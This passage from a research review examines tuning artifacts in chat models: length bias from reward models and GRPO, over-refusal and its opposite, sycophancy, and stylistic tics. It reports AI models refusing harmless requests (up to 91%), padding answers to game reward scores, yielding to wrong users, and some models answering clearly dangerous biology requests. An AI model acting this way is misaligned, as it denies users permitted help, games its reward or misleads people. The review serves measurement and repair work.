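where $\bar r_b$ is the average score in bucket $b$, $w_b$ is the fraction of all responses in that bucket, and $\bar r$ without a subscript is the overall average. If training only moved responses into longer, higher-scoring buckets, the share would be zero.

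| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, trained on the reward model | Win rate, trained on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that longer responses explain 70% to 90% of the gain in reward score on WebGPT and RLCD. Under ordinary training, their figure for WebGPT is 98%, but training lengthened those responses so much that few length buckets held examples from both before and after. When they used a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, the lengths overlapped more, and length explained 85% of the gain on WebGPT and 81% on RLCD. Responses on Stack were already close to the maximum length, so there was less room to raise the score by lengthening them.

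The last two columns come from a second experiment. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close each response came to a target length, which they set above the model's usual length. An automated judge then compared the trained models with the starting model. Models trained on length won these comparisons about as often as models trained on a real reward model.

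Any preference the judge had for long responses can explain at most part of the result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those responses were longer than the ones from the model trained on length. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the reference model ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

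The evaluators' bias toward longer responses was small, but it became strong in the reward models. The longer response was preferred in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, 60% of Stack comparisons and 63% of RLCD comparisons, yet the correlation between a response's length and its reward model score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models had learned little from most comparisons, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to favor the longer response.

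### Correcting the score

The same bias affects benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval, for example, has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and reports how often the model wins. Its designers at first left length uncorrected because human raters showed a similar bias. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, longer answers proved to be an easy way to raise a model's rank.

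Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions. With a fixed baseline, it has the form

$$P(\text{model wins on } x)=\sigma\Big(q+c\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\Big)+k\,d_x\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the reward-model formula, and $q$ measures the model's quality relative to the baseline. In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers to instruction $x$, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $c$ measures how strongly the judge's choices depend on length. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, a thousand extra words have little more effect than several hundred. In the last term, $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the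 baseline, and $k$ is how much that difficulty matters for this model.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose a model's answers are exactly as good as the baseline's but typically one standard deviation longer. Then $q$ is zero, and for simplicity we can set the instruction term to zero as well. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, the length term is about 0.45 if $c$ is 0.59. The model then appears to beat the baseline $\sigma(0.45)$, or 61%, of the time. Setting the length term to zero gives a corrected win rate of $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. If half of that 0.45 had come from better content instead, the corrected win rate would be $\sigma(0.225)$, or 56%.

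The correction changed scores on the real leaderboard substantially. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, so its win rate against itself was 50%. It scored 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise. The correction narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which suggests that some of their developers had been tuning them to a judge biased toward long answers.

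The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging but not decisive, because the comparison covered only 38 models and Arena users may also favor surface features.

The corrected score can still be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues had to guard against a developer shortening answers wherever the model does badly, so that the regression attributes the poor results to brevity. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to aim for changed.

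Correcting a score for length, even perfectly, does not change the model. In the worked example, the corrected score falls to 50%, but users still receive the same padded answers. Using regression to subtract the effect of formatting also leaves the model unchanged. Length-controlled AlpacaEval may still have helped indirectly, by giving developers less reason to build models that pad their answers.

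### Repairing the reward

Subtracting the effect of length from the reward differs from subtracting it from a benchmark score, because developers then train the model on the corrected reward. This could remove the length bias, but it could also fail in ways that don't matter for a leaderboard, because training reinforces any flaw in the reward that the correction missed.

Singhal and colleagues first tried the obvious repairs, but none worked on all three of their datasets. Penalizing length made training fail on two of them, because the score stopped improving. Discarding comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often worked very well on Stack. The model trained on the balanced data gave shorter responses than it had before reinforcement learning, and the judge preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on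 balanced data predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two small output layers, called heads, that share the same underlying network. Training encourages the first head's score to correlate with length and discourages this in the second, so the second has to rely on content. Developers then discard the first head and use the second head's score as the reward. According to the paper, this almost eliminates the correlation between reward and length and produces a clearly better language model.

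*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model. For each response, the method fits a line relating score to length among other responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then subtracts the score the line predicts. If responses of about 300 words usually score 2.0, one that scores 2.5 gets an adjusted score of 0.5. RewardBench tests how well reward models pick the better response. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, the method raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points.

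Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that methods such as ODIN and the simple penalty wrongly treat the relationship between length and reward as linear. They first train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias. They then train a much smaller network to predict the reward model's scores from response length alone. Finally, they retrain the reward model to rank responses correctly while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They alternate between training the two networks so that the small one can fit any bias that remains. The curve it learned rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or dipped slightly.

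Zhao and colleagues also compared the methods directly, and the table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The first two columns of figures show how often each reward model agreed with the human choice when that choice was the longer response and when it was the shorter one. The last two describe a language model after direct preference optimization on comparisons that the reward model labelled. Win rates are against the language model before this training.

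| Reward model | Correct when the longer response was chosen | Correct when the shorter response was chosen | Average response, tokens | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| Two heads (ODIN) | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

A reward model with no length bias should do about equally well in the first two columns, unless one kind of comparison is harder. Fitting the curve cut the gap between them from 24 points to 8 and shortened responses by nearly a third. On Gemma2-9B, another open model, it cut the gap from 33 points to under 3. The ordinary reward model for Gemma2-9B was right less than half the time when people chose the shorter response.

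ODIN did much less in these tests than its own paper suggests. Part of the reason may be that a low correlation is compatible with a substantial bias if the relationship is curved. Methods also often do worse when competitors test them. The fitted curve has not yet been tested in a similar way by outsiders, or under full reinforcement learning, which Zhao and colleagues did not run because of its cost. Leftover biases have the most opportunity to appear during long optimization against a reward.

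Correcting for length can also go too far. If longer answers are better on average because they contain more evidence or explain more steps, making the reward independent of length under-rewards them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero, and that some users ask for detail. They mention a method by Bu and colleagues (2025) that adjusts the correction to the prompt, which seems closer to what users want.

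### A length effect in the training algorithm

These repairs would not help if the training algorithm lengthened responses even with a perfect reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in GRPO, a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where anyone's preference for long answers can't be the cause.

GRPO generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each one's reward $R_i$ with the group's average. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. The algorithm then divides by the answer's length, so each token of answer $y_i$ receives a push of roughly

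$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose four of eight answers to a sum are right, with a reward of 1, and the other four get 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones of −1. In a wrong answer of 200 tokens, each token gets a push of −0.005. In a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens, each gets only −0.0005. Rambling dilutes the penalty. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

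Liu and colleagues removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "done right". In tests on a small Qwen model learning mathematics, responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward improved. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the improvement slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, that later growth largely stopped and wrong answers became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. The early growth may well have been useful reasoning, but the later growth looks more like padding.

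Liu and colleagues then checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't divide by length, and found that all five do. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where dividing by length does no harm because every block of text is equally long.

Later work supports the mechanism but disagrees about how large the effect is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on right answers, as the explanation predicts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones under GRPO, but this could be because hard questions lead to both long answers and mistakes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is minor in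 GRPO, where the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly cancel, and more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm.

Of all the fixes for length bias, leaving out the division by length comes closest to removing a cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends it as a one-line change when responses are getting longer but not more accurate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, lists seven other methods that leave out the division, including one from the developer of the Kimi models. But the change only stops the algorithm from adding length, so the model will still learn to write long answers if the reward favours them.

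### Padding in deployed models

If these repairs had worked in practice, recent chat models should be more concise than older ones. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 models on YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short response. Some are vague or empty messages, such as "help", where the model should ask what the user needs. Others are factual questions that can be answered in a few words, and the rest ask for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest response that was still clear and correct, and counted how many characters a model used beyond that. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three categories.

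The most concise model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, with an excess of 23 characters. For comparison, answering "The capital of France is Paris." instead of "Paris" adds 26. GPT-4 had an excess of 51 and GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the test, had 87, but both were still among the ten most concise. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also gave the planet's diameter, and the last two added bulleted lists of facts.

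The trend over time is less clear than the example suggests. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21. Date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation, and if there were no trend, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. The safer conclusion is that models had not become more concise. Excess length also varied widely by kind of prompt. GPT-5 was the most concise model on factual questions, with a median excess of 8.5 characters. GPT-5.2 added only 21 characters to one-line code but 190 to vague messages, where it tended to guess what the user wanted.

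YapBench has limits as evidence about products. Its prompts are deliberately simple, and a model that answered everything in one word would score very well. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks that need detail as a check on this. They also tested the models without a system prompt, so an app whose developer asks for brevity may be less wordy than the results suggest. But this makes the results more useful for judging the models themselves, since no instruction affected the length of their answers. The ranking covers only models available at the end of 2025.

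The total amount of text that models generate has grown much faster. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. According to DatologyAI's paper, Epoch estimated that their length was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and 5 a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models had come to produce about eight times as many tokens as ordinary models.

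These figures don't directly measure padding. A model may write three pages of working to solve a hard equation and then give a one-line answer, and the working may be what made the answer right. YapBench counts only the visible answer, and by that measure turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning mode barely changed the excess length, from 87 characters to 90. The growth in reasoning is therefore mostly separate from length bias, but the same is harder to say of the growth among ordinary models.

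DatologyAI tried to separate the effect of extra words from that of step-by-step reasoning in small models that answer questions about images. Extra words without reasoning did not improve accuracy on any group of tasks. Models that reasoned at length beat the company's concise models on four of eight groups at two billion weights, but on only one at four billion. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this result because it made its models concise by curating their training data. Large models working on difficult mathematics could also easily give a different result. The finding about extra words without reasoning is more likely to hold up, and it suggests that much padding could be cut without making answers worse.

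Developers have meanwhile given customers more control. OpenAI lets them choose a level of reasoning effort, and moving from medium to high produces about 1.6 times as many tokens. Borisov and colleagues note that some models also have a verbosity setting. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* makes a good case for such controls, since the right length for many requests is unclear until the user states it. But a setting only suppresses the fault, since people who never change it still get the default that preference tuning shaped.

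### Applying the seven tests

Models fail the tests of length bias that outsiders can check most easily. On new prompts with no system prompt, even the most concise of 76 models wrote more than it needed to, and newer versions were not reliably better. It is unknown how often padding bothers people in real conversations, because a long reply to an open-ended request may be what the user wanted.

The results on causes are more encouraging. Researchers have traced one source of extra length to a line of code and another to reward models that exaggerate people's mild preference for longer answers. They can eliminate the first and greatly reduce the second in small open models. The reduction doesn't seem to make answers too short to be useful, since the models Zhao and colleagues trained with the fitted curve also improved on tests of conversation and instruction following. Outsiders can see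 little of what commercial developers have done with these methods.

By the strict standard, therefore, length bias is not fixed, though a lenient judge could call it tolerable. An extra sentence about Jupiter takes a few seconds to read, and even a high rate of such answers does little harm per person. Counting length bias as a success for these reasons supports only a forecast that sycophancy will become tolerable by the same lenient standard.

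Developers may not have tried very hard to fix length bias. Many customers pay by the token, so the developer does not always bear the cost of padding, and some users like detail. A supporter of the forecast could therefore argue that the record reflects low priority and that a more harmful fault would get more attention. But every repair to the reward described here relies on an exact measure of length, and there is no equivalent measure for flattery.

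## Over-refusal and its opposite

Trimming padding from an answer does the user little harm. Reducing refusals is riskier, because a developer can appear to fix over-refusal while making the model comply with requests it should refuse.

### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose a model gives every request a risk score and refuses those that score above a threshold $t$. Harmless requests score around 0 and harmful ones around 2, and in each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The groups overlap because some harmless requests look alarming, such as a novelist's question about poisons, and some harmful ones look ordinary. The two error rates are

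$$P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmless})=1-\Phi(t),\qquad P(\text{answer}\mid\text{harmful})=\Phi(t-2)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

With a threshold of 1, the model refuses about 16% of harmless requests and answers about 16% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts false refusals to about 2% but lets through half of the harmful requests. Both errors fall only if the model discriminates better, which here means a wider gap between the two groups' scores. If harmful requests scored around 3 instead, a threshold of 1.5 would bring each error down to about 7%.

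Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two rates:

$$J = P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmful})-P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmless})$$

A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing has a J of 0. In the example, J is 0.68 at a threshold of 1, 0.48 at a threshold of 2, and 0.87 after discrimination improves.

J treats the two errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $c_0$ the cost of refusing a harmless request and $c_1$ the cost of answering a harmful one. In the original example, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

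$$t^*=1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_0}{\pi\,c_1}$$

If one request in a thousand is harmful and answering it is a thousand times as bad as a false refusal, the best threshold for refusing is about 1. If answering it is 100,000 times as bad, the best threshold falls to about −1.3, and the model should refuse 90% of harmless requests. A developer can therefore reasonably choose heavy over-refusal in a dangerous field if its model is poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

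### Early tests and the loosening that followed

*XSTest* (2023) was the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal. It had 250 hand-written safe prompts, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). Several leading models refused safe requests that merely resembled unsafe ones, and one version of Meta's Llama 2 dismissed questions such as how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". *XSTest* attributes such refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to certain words regardless of what the request means. Changing the system prompt altered how often models refused, but did not consistently make them safe without also making them over-refuse.

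Cui, Chiang and colleagues built *OR-Bench* by automatically rewriting toxic prompts into safe ones that models were likely to refuse. They produced 80,000 prompts, about 1,000 of them especially hard, and added 600 toxic prompts to catch models that would answer anything. Across 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests too. This pattern would arise if each model refused requests that seemed harmful beyond some threshold, and models differed more in where that threshold was set than in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

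Developers then began to compete on low rates of false refusal, and some models now hardly refuse at all. Weidener and colleagues tested each model 75 times with clearly dangerous biology requests, and Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once. Meta may well have overcorrected, since Llama 2 was notorious for refusing, but the early tests used different prompts, so the results can't confirm this. Mistral's models may never have refused much. In an earlier test of questions about controlled substances, cited by Weidener and colleagues, a Mistral model attempted every question, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%.

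### Safe completions

OpenAI tried to avoid the choice between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of training based on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about fireworks in one wording and refused it in another, although the information requested was the same.

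Their alternative judges the response. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a request about a dangerous process has three possible responses. Full instructions are very helpful but unsafe, so with $h=1$ and $s=0$ they earn nothing. A bare refusal might have $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ and earn 0.1. A safe overview with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ would earn 0.6, so training favours it. The helpfulness score also gives credit for useful alternatives when the model can't safely do what the user asked.

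Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new method made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on other prompts. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new method but differed in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses were also less harmful. Among those to biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

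Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, reached similar conclusions. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

These results suggest a real improvement, though more for borderline requests than for over-refusal. On clearly harmless prompts, helpfulness rose only slightly in the controlled comparison. The largest gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and general safety advice scores 2, so a large part of that gain may come from more informative refusals.

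Safe completions did not end over-refusal in GPT-5 either. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 31,920 harmless health prompts written to be close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Models tuned for safety often refused up to 80% of the hardest prompts, and large models such as GPT-5 refused more than many smaller ones. Models would presumably refuse far fewer of patients' everyday questions.

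### Refusals in current models

Weidener and colleagues ran the most informative recent comparison in May 2026. Their 141 biology prompts form 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the same protein-design task but changes the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. They ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models. Another 15 prompts are clearly dangerous requests with no medical or defensive purpose.

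The table gives refusal rates for some of these models. J compares the clearly dangerous prompts with the harmless ones.

| Model | Harmless | Dual-use | Clearly dangerous | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
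| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 100% | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 |

Nine models on the updated *RefusalBench* leaderboard refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests, but they also refused between 3% and 91% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a model can keep both error rates low, at least on these prompts.

Weidener and colleagues' main analysis puts the dual-use prompts in place of the clearly dangerous ones, which lowers Gemini's J from 0.92 to 0.13. It's less clear that refusal is the right response there, because the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. Gemini answered 64% of them only in part, with caveats, so a count of refusals misses much of its caution. The dual-use prompts are still useful for telling a low threshold from poor discrimination. Under the bell-curve model, the gap between the groups' average scores is

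$$d=\Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{dual-use})\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmless})\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. The gap is about 2.8 for Grok 4.20 and 0.3 for Kimi K2.6. Kimi is cautious about biology in general and barely distinguishes one target from another.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. This could not improve detection, because the earlier versions already refused every dual-use and clearly dangerous prompt. Opus 4.8 refused 57% of harmless prompts, though two of the three judge models had changed by then. Nearly all the Claude refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of standard templates and perhaps a filter outside the model. The test therefore measures the service a researcher would use, and can't show how much of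 the caution comes from the model's own training.

### Claude Fable 5's classifiers

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had an explicit filter. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects, so refusals largely moved from the model to a separate layer. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Developers using the model's programming interface got a refusal unless they had switched on the same fallback.

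Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Scientific tests triggered them much more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which involves long practical work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. The lower score reflects what a user would receive without the fallback to Opus 4.8, and is a poor measure of Fable 5's scientific ability.

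Anthropic deliberately accepted many of these errors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Late in June it also introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which causes more false alarms in routine coding. This reasoning follows the cost formula, in which $c_1$ rises and the best threshold falls as a model becomes able to do more damage. Conversely, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Claude Opus 5 has no biology fallbacks because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

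Later releases relaxed the rules. In August, after rewriting the guidelines for its biology classifier and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its testing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the classifier had become better at telling harmless from dual-use requests and still generally caught the dual-use ones. But the announcement gives no before-and-after rate for missed harmful requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a higher threshold.

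Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by about 60%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges that part of this reduction came from allowing users to look for software vulnerabilities. That part reflects a change in what counts as harmful. Professional life-science research still went to the Opus models. Vetted scientists and security workers could apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an expansion of these programmes in November. Vetting is a promising way to better distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, because the same request carries different risks when it comes from a verified vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account.

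The confusion over blowing up balloons was an artifact in the sense used here, which excludes deliberate caution and the behaviour of a separate filter. The best current models suggest that developers can largely overcome such errors. But the rebound in Opus 4.7 and the near-total compliance of several other models make it hard to call over-refusal fixed across the industry. By a lenient standard it might count as a success because a remedy exists, but the stricter tests also require that the repair last and not increase the opposite error.

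### Yielding and stubbornness

The threshold model also fits sycophancy when a user disputes an answer. The model estimates how strong the user's case is and changes its answer if the estimate is high enough. It can err by yielding to a user who is wrong or by resisting one who is right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) points out that studies have mostly counted only the correct answers that models abandon, a measure on which a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly.

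Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both errors in four small open models. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer without evidence. When a model answered incorrectly, the user supplied a passage supporting the right answer, either as a reference note or as the user's own view. The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimization to withstand unsupported pressure. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

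| Questions | Yielding without evidence | Correcting itself after a reference note | Correcting itself after the user's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −27 | 0 | −3 |
| Little-known facts | −42 | +10 | +11 |
| Fact-checking | −33 | −54 | −49 |
| Mathematical reasoning | −26 | −18 | −53 |

Subtracting the yielding rate from the correction rate gives a version of J. When the user presents the evidence as a personal view, J rises on the first two sets of questions and falls on the last two. The same training made the model more discerning on some subjects and only more stubborn on others. Measured by yielding alone, the training would have appeared to succeed on all four sets. Training on both goals at once helped, but every model still failed to improve on both goals in at least one set of questions.

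Frontier models show a similar trade-off. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) had either the user or an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook, contradict a model's answer to a factual question. The contradiction was correct in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus looks far less sycophantic on this measure. But Opus also followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Opus was less likely to change its answer in general, and it gave the reliable source only slightly more weight than the user.

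System prompts that warned against sycophancy also made models less willing to follow reliable sources, although the prompts mentioned only the user. Across the frontier models, the decline in sycophancy and the decline in following reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87. In open models, Shapira and colleagues disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, which also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Ma and colleagues found considerable overlap between the internal components behind yielding and those behind justified correction. If the two behaviours share components, developers can't count on removing one without weakening the other.

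Some remedies for sycophancy make models not just stubborn but contrarian. *SWAY* (2026) tested models on moral judgments, preferences and debates. A plain instruction to avoid sycophancy made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user's stance, but made Llama more sycophantic. Prompting the models instead to reason about how they would respond to the opposite stance brought the measured bias close to zero in most cases.

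Overcorrection can also come from training. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) examined 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and the user tentatively suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Rejecting them can be reasonable, since the user offered no evidence, but a good model should be more willing to reconsider when it was unsure of its own answer. The paper's reinforcement-learning method, which takes the model's uncertainty into account, raised acceptance to between 65% and 80%, and the models still strongly resisted false suggestions.

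*Room to Reconsider* also suggests that discrimination can improve. Even a challenge with no information could lead the model to correct itself when it had room to reason before replying. Both errors can therefore be reduced, at least on questions with a known answer. Praise for a novel is harder to handle this way, because there may be no agreed rating against which to measure flattery or undue harshness.

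### Pressure from users

Over-refusal is easier to repair because people who meet it usually know that something has gone wrong. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose sessions stopped partway through a task, and a running joke that the model would not explain how babies are made. Anthropic eased those safeguards within two months of launch. Governments and security researchers look for the opposite error, so developers hear about mistakes in both directions.

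Sycophancy draws much less of this pressure. People may complain about extreme cases, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but someone who enjoys a model's praise, or whose false belief it has just confirmed, may see no reason to complain.

User feedback may even push the threshold the wrong way. Users will be annoyed when a model rejects a valid correction, and also when it rightly rejects a mistaken one. They may give a thumbs-down in both cases, and a developer who tries to reduce those complaints without checking who was right will train the model to yield. Developers can counter this by using questions with known answers to test whether the model yields when it is right and whether it resists when it is wrong. But they would have to keep testing without the public ridicule that made it embarrassing to leave over-refusal unfixed.

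## Stylistic tics, boilerplate and formatting habits

The best-known stylistic tics of chat models are stock phrases, favoured words and punctuation, and formatting habits. People tend to notice a tic later than a needless refusal, but once someone has identified it, a program can count it.

### Stock phrases and favoured words

"As an AI language model" opened many of ChatGPT's early replies, usually before a caveat or a refusal. It seems to have largely disappeared from ordinary conversation, though this impression comes from common experience, not a careful count. The phrase was easy to target because developers can search training examples for a fixed string and rewrite them, and few users would miss it.

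Cheerful openers such as "Certainly!" are harder to get rid of because evaluators like them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared responses that had an affirmative tone with otherwise identical copies without it. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the affirmative version 89% of the time. People seem to share this preference, but much more weakly. In votes by Chatbot Arena users, 7.3% of preferred responses had an affirmative tone, compared with 6.5% of rejected ones.

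The fullest evidence on the words language models favour comes from scientific papers. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 14.4 million abstracts from 2010 to June 2024 in PubMed, a library of biomedical research. The researchers extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict what share of abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted, and "underscores" and "showcasing" more than 10 times as often. "Potential" was already common, so its relative rise was small, but the share of abstracts containing it was 4.5 percentage points higher than predicted.

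Covid had also changed the vocabulary of these abstracts, but almost entirely through words for new subject matter, such as "remdesivir". The excess words of 2024 were nearly all style words, and two-thirds of these 319 style words were verbs.

Counts of published text measure a model's habits only indirectly. Suppose that a share $a$ of abstracts went through a language model, and that a share $m$ of those still contain a given word when they are published. If $q$ is the share of abstracts that would contain the word without any models, and $p$ the share that actually do, then

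$$p-q = a\,(m-q)$$

Processing an abstract with a model can raise its chance of containing a given word by at most 100 percentage points, so the share of abstracts processed must be at least the word's observed frequency minus its expected frequency without models. Kobak and colleagues use this to infer from the word "potential" that models had processed at least 4.5% of abstracts. Combining many words raised that minimum to 11%.

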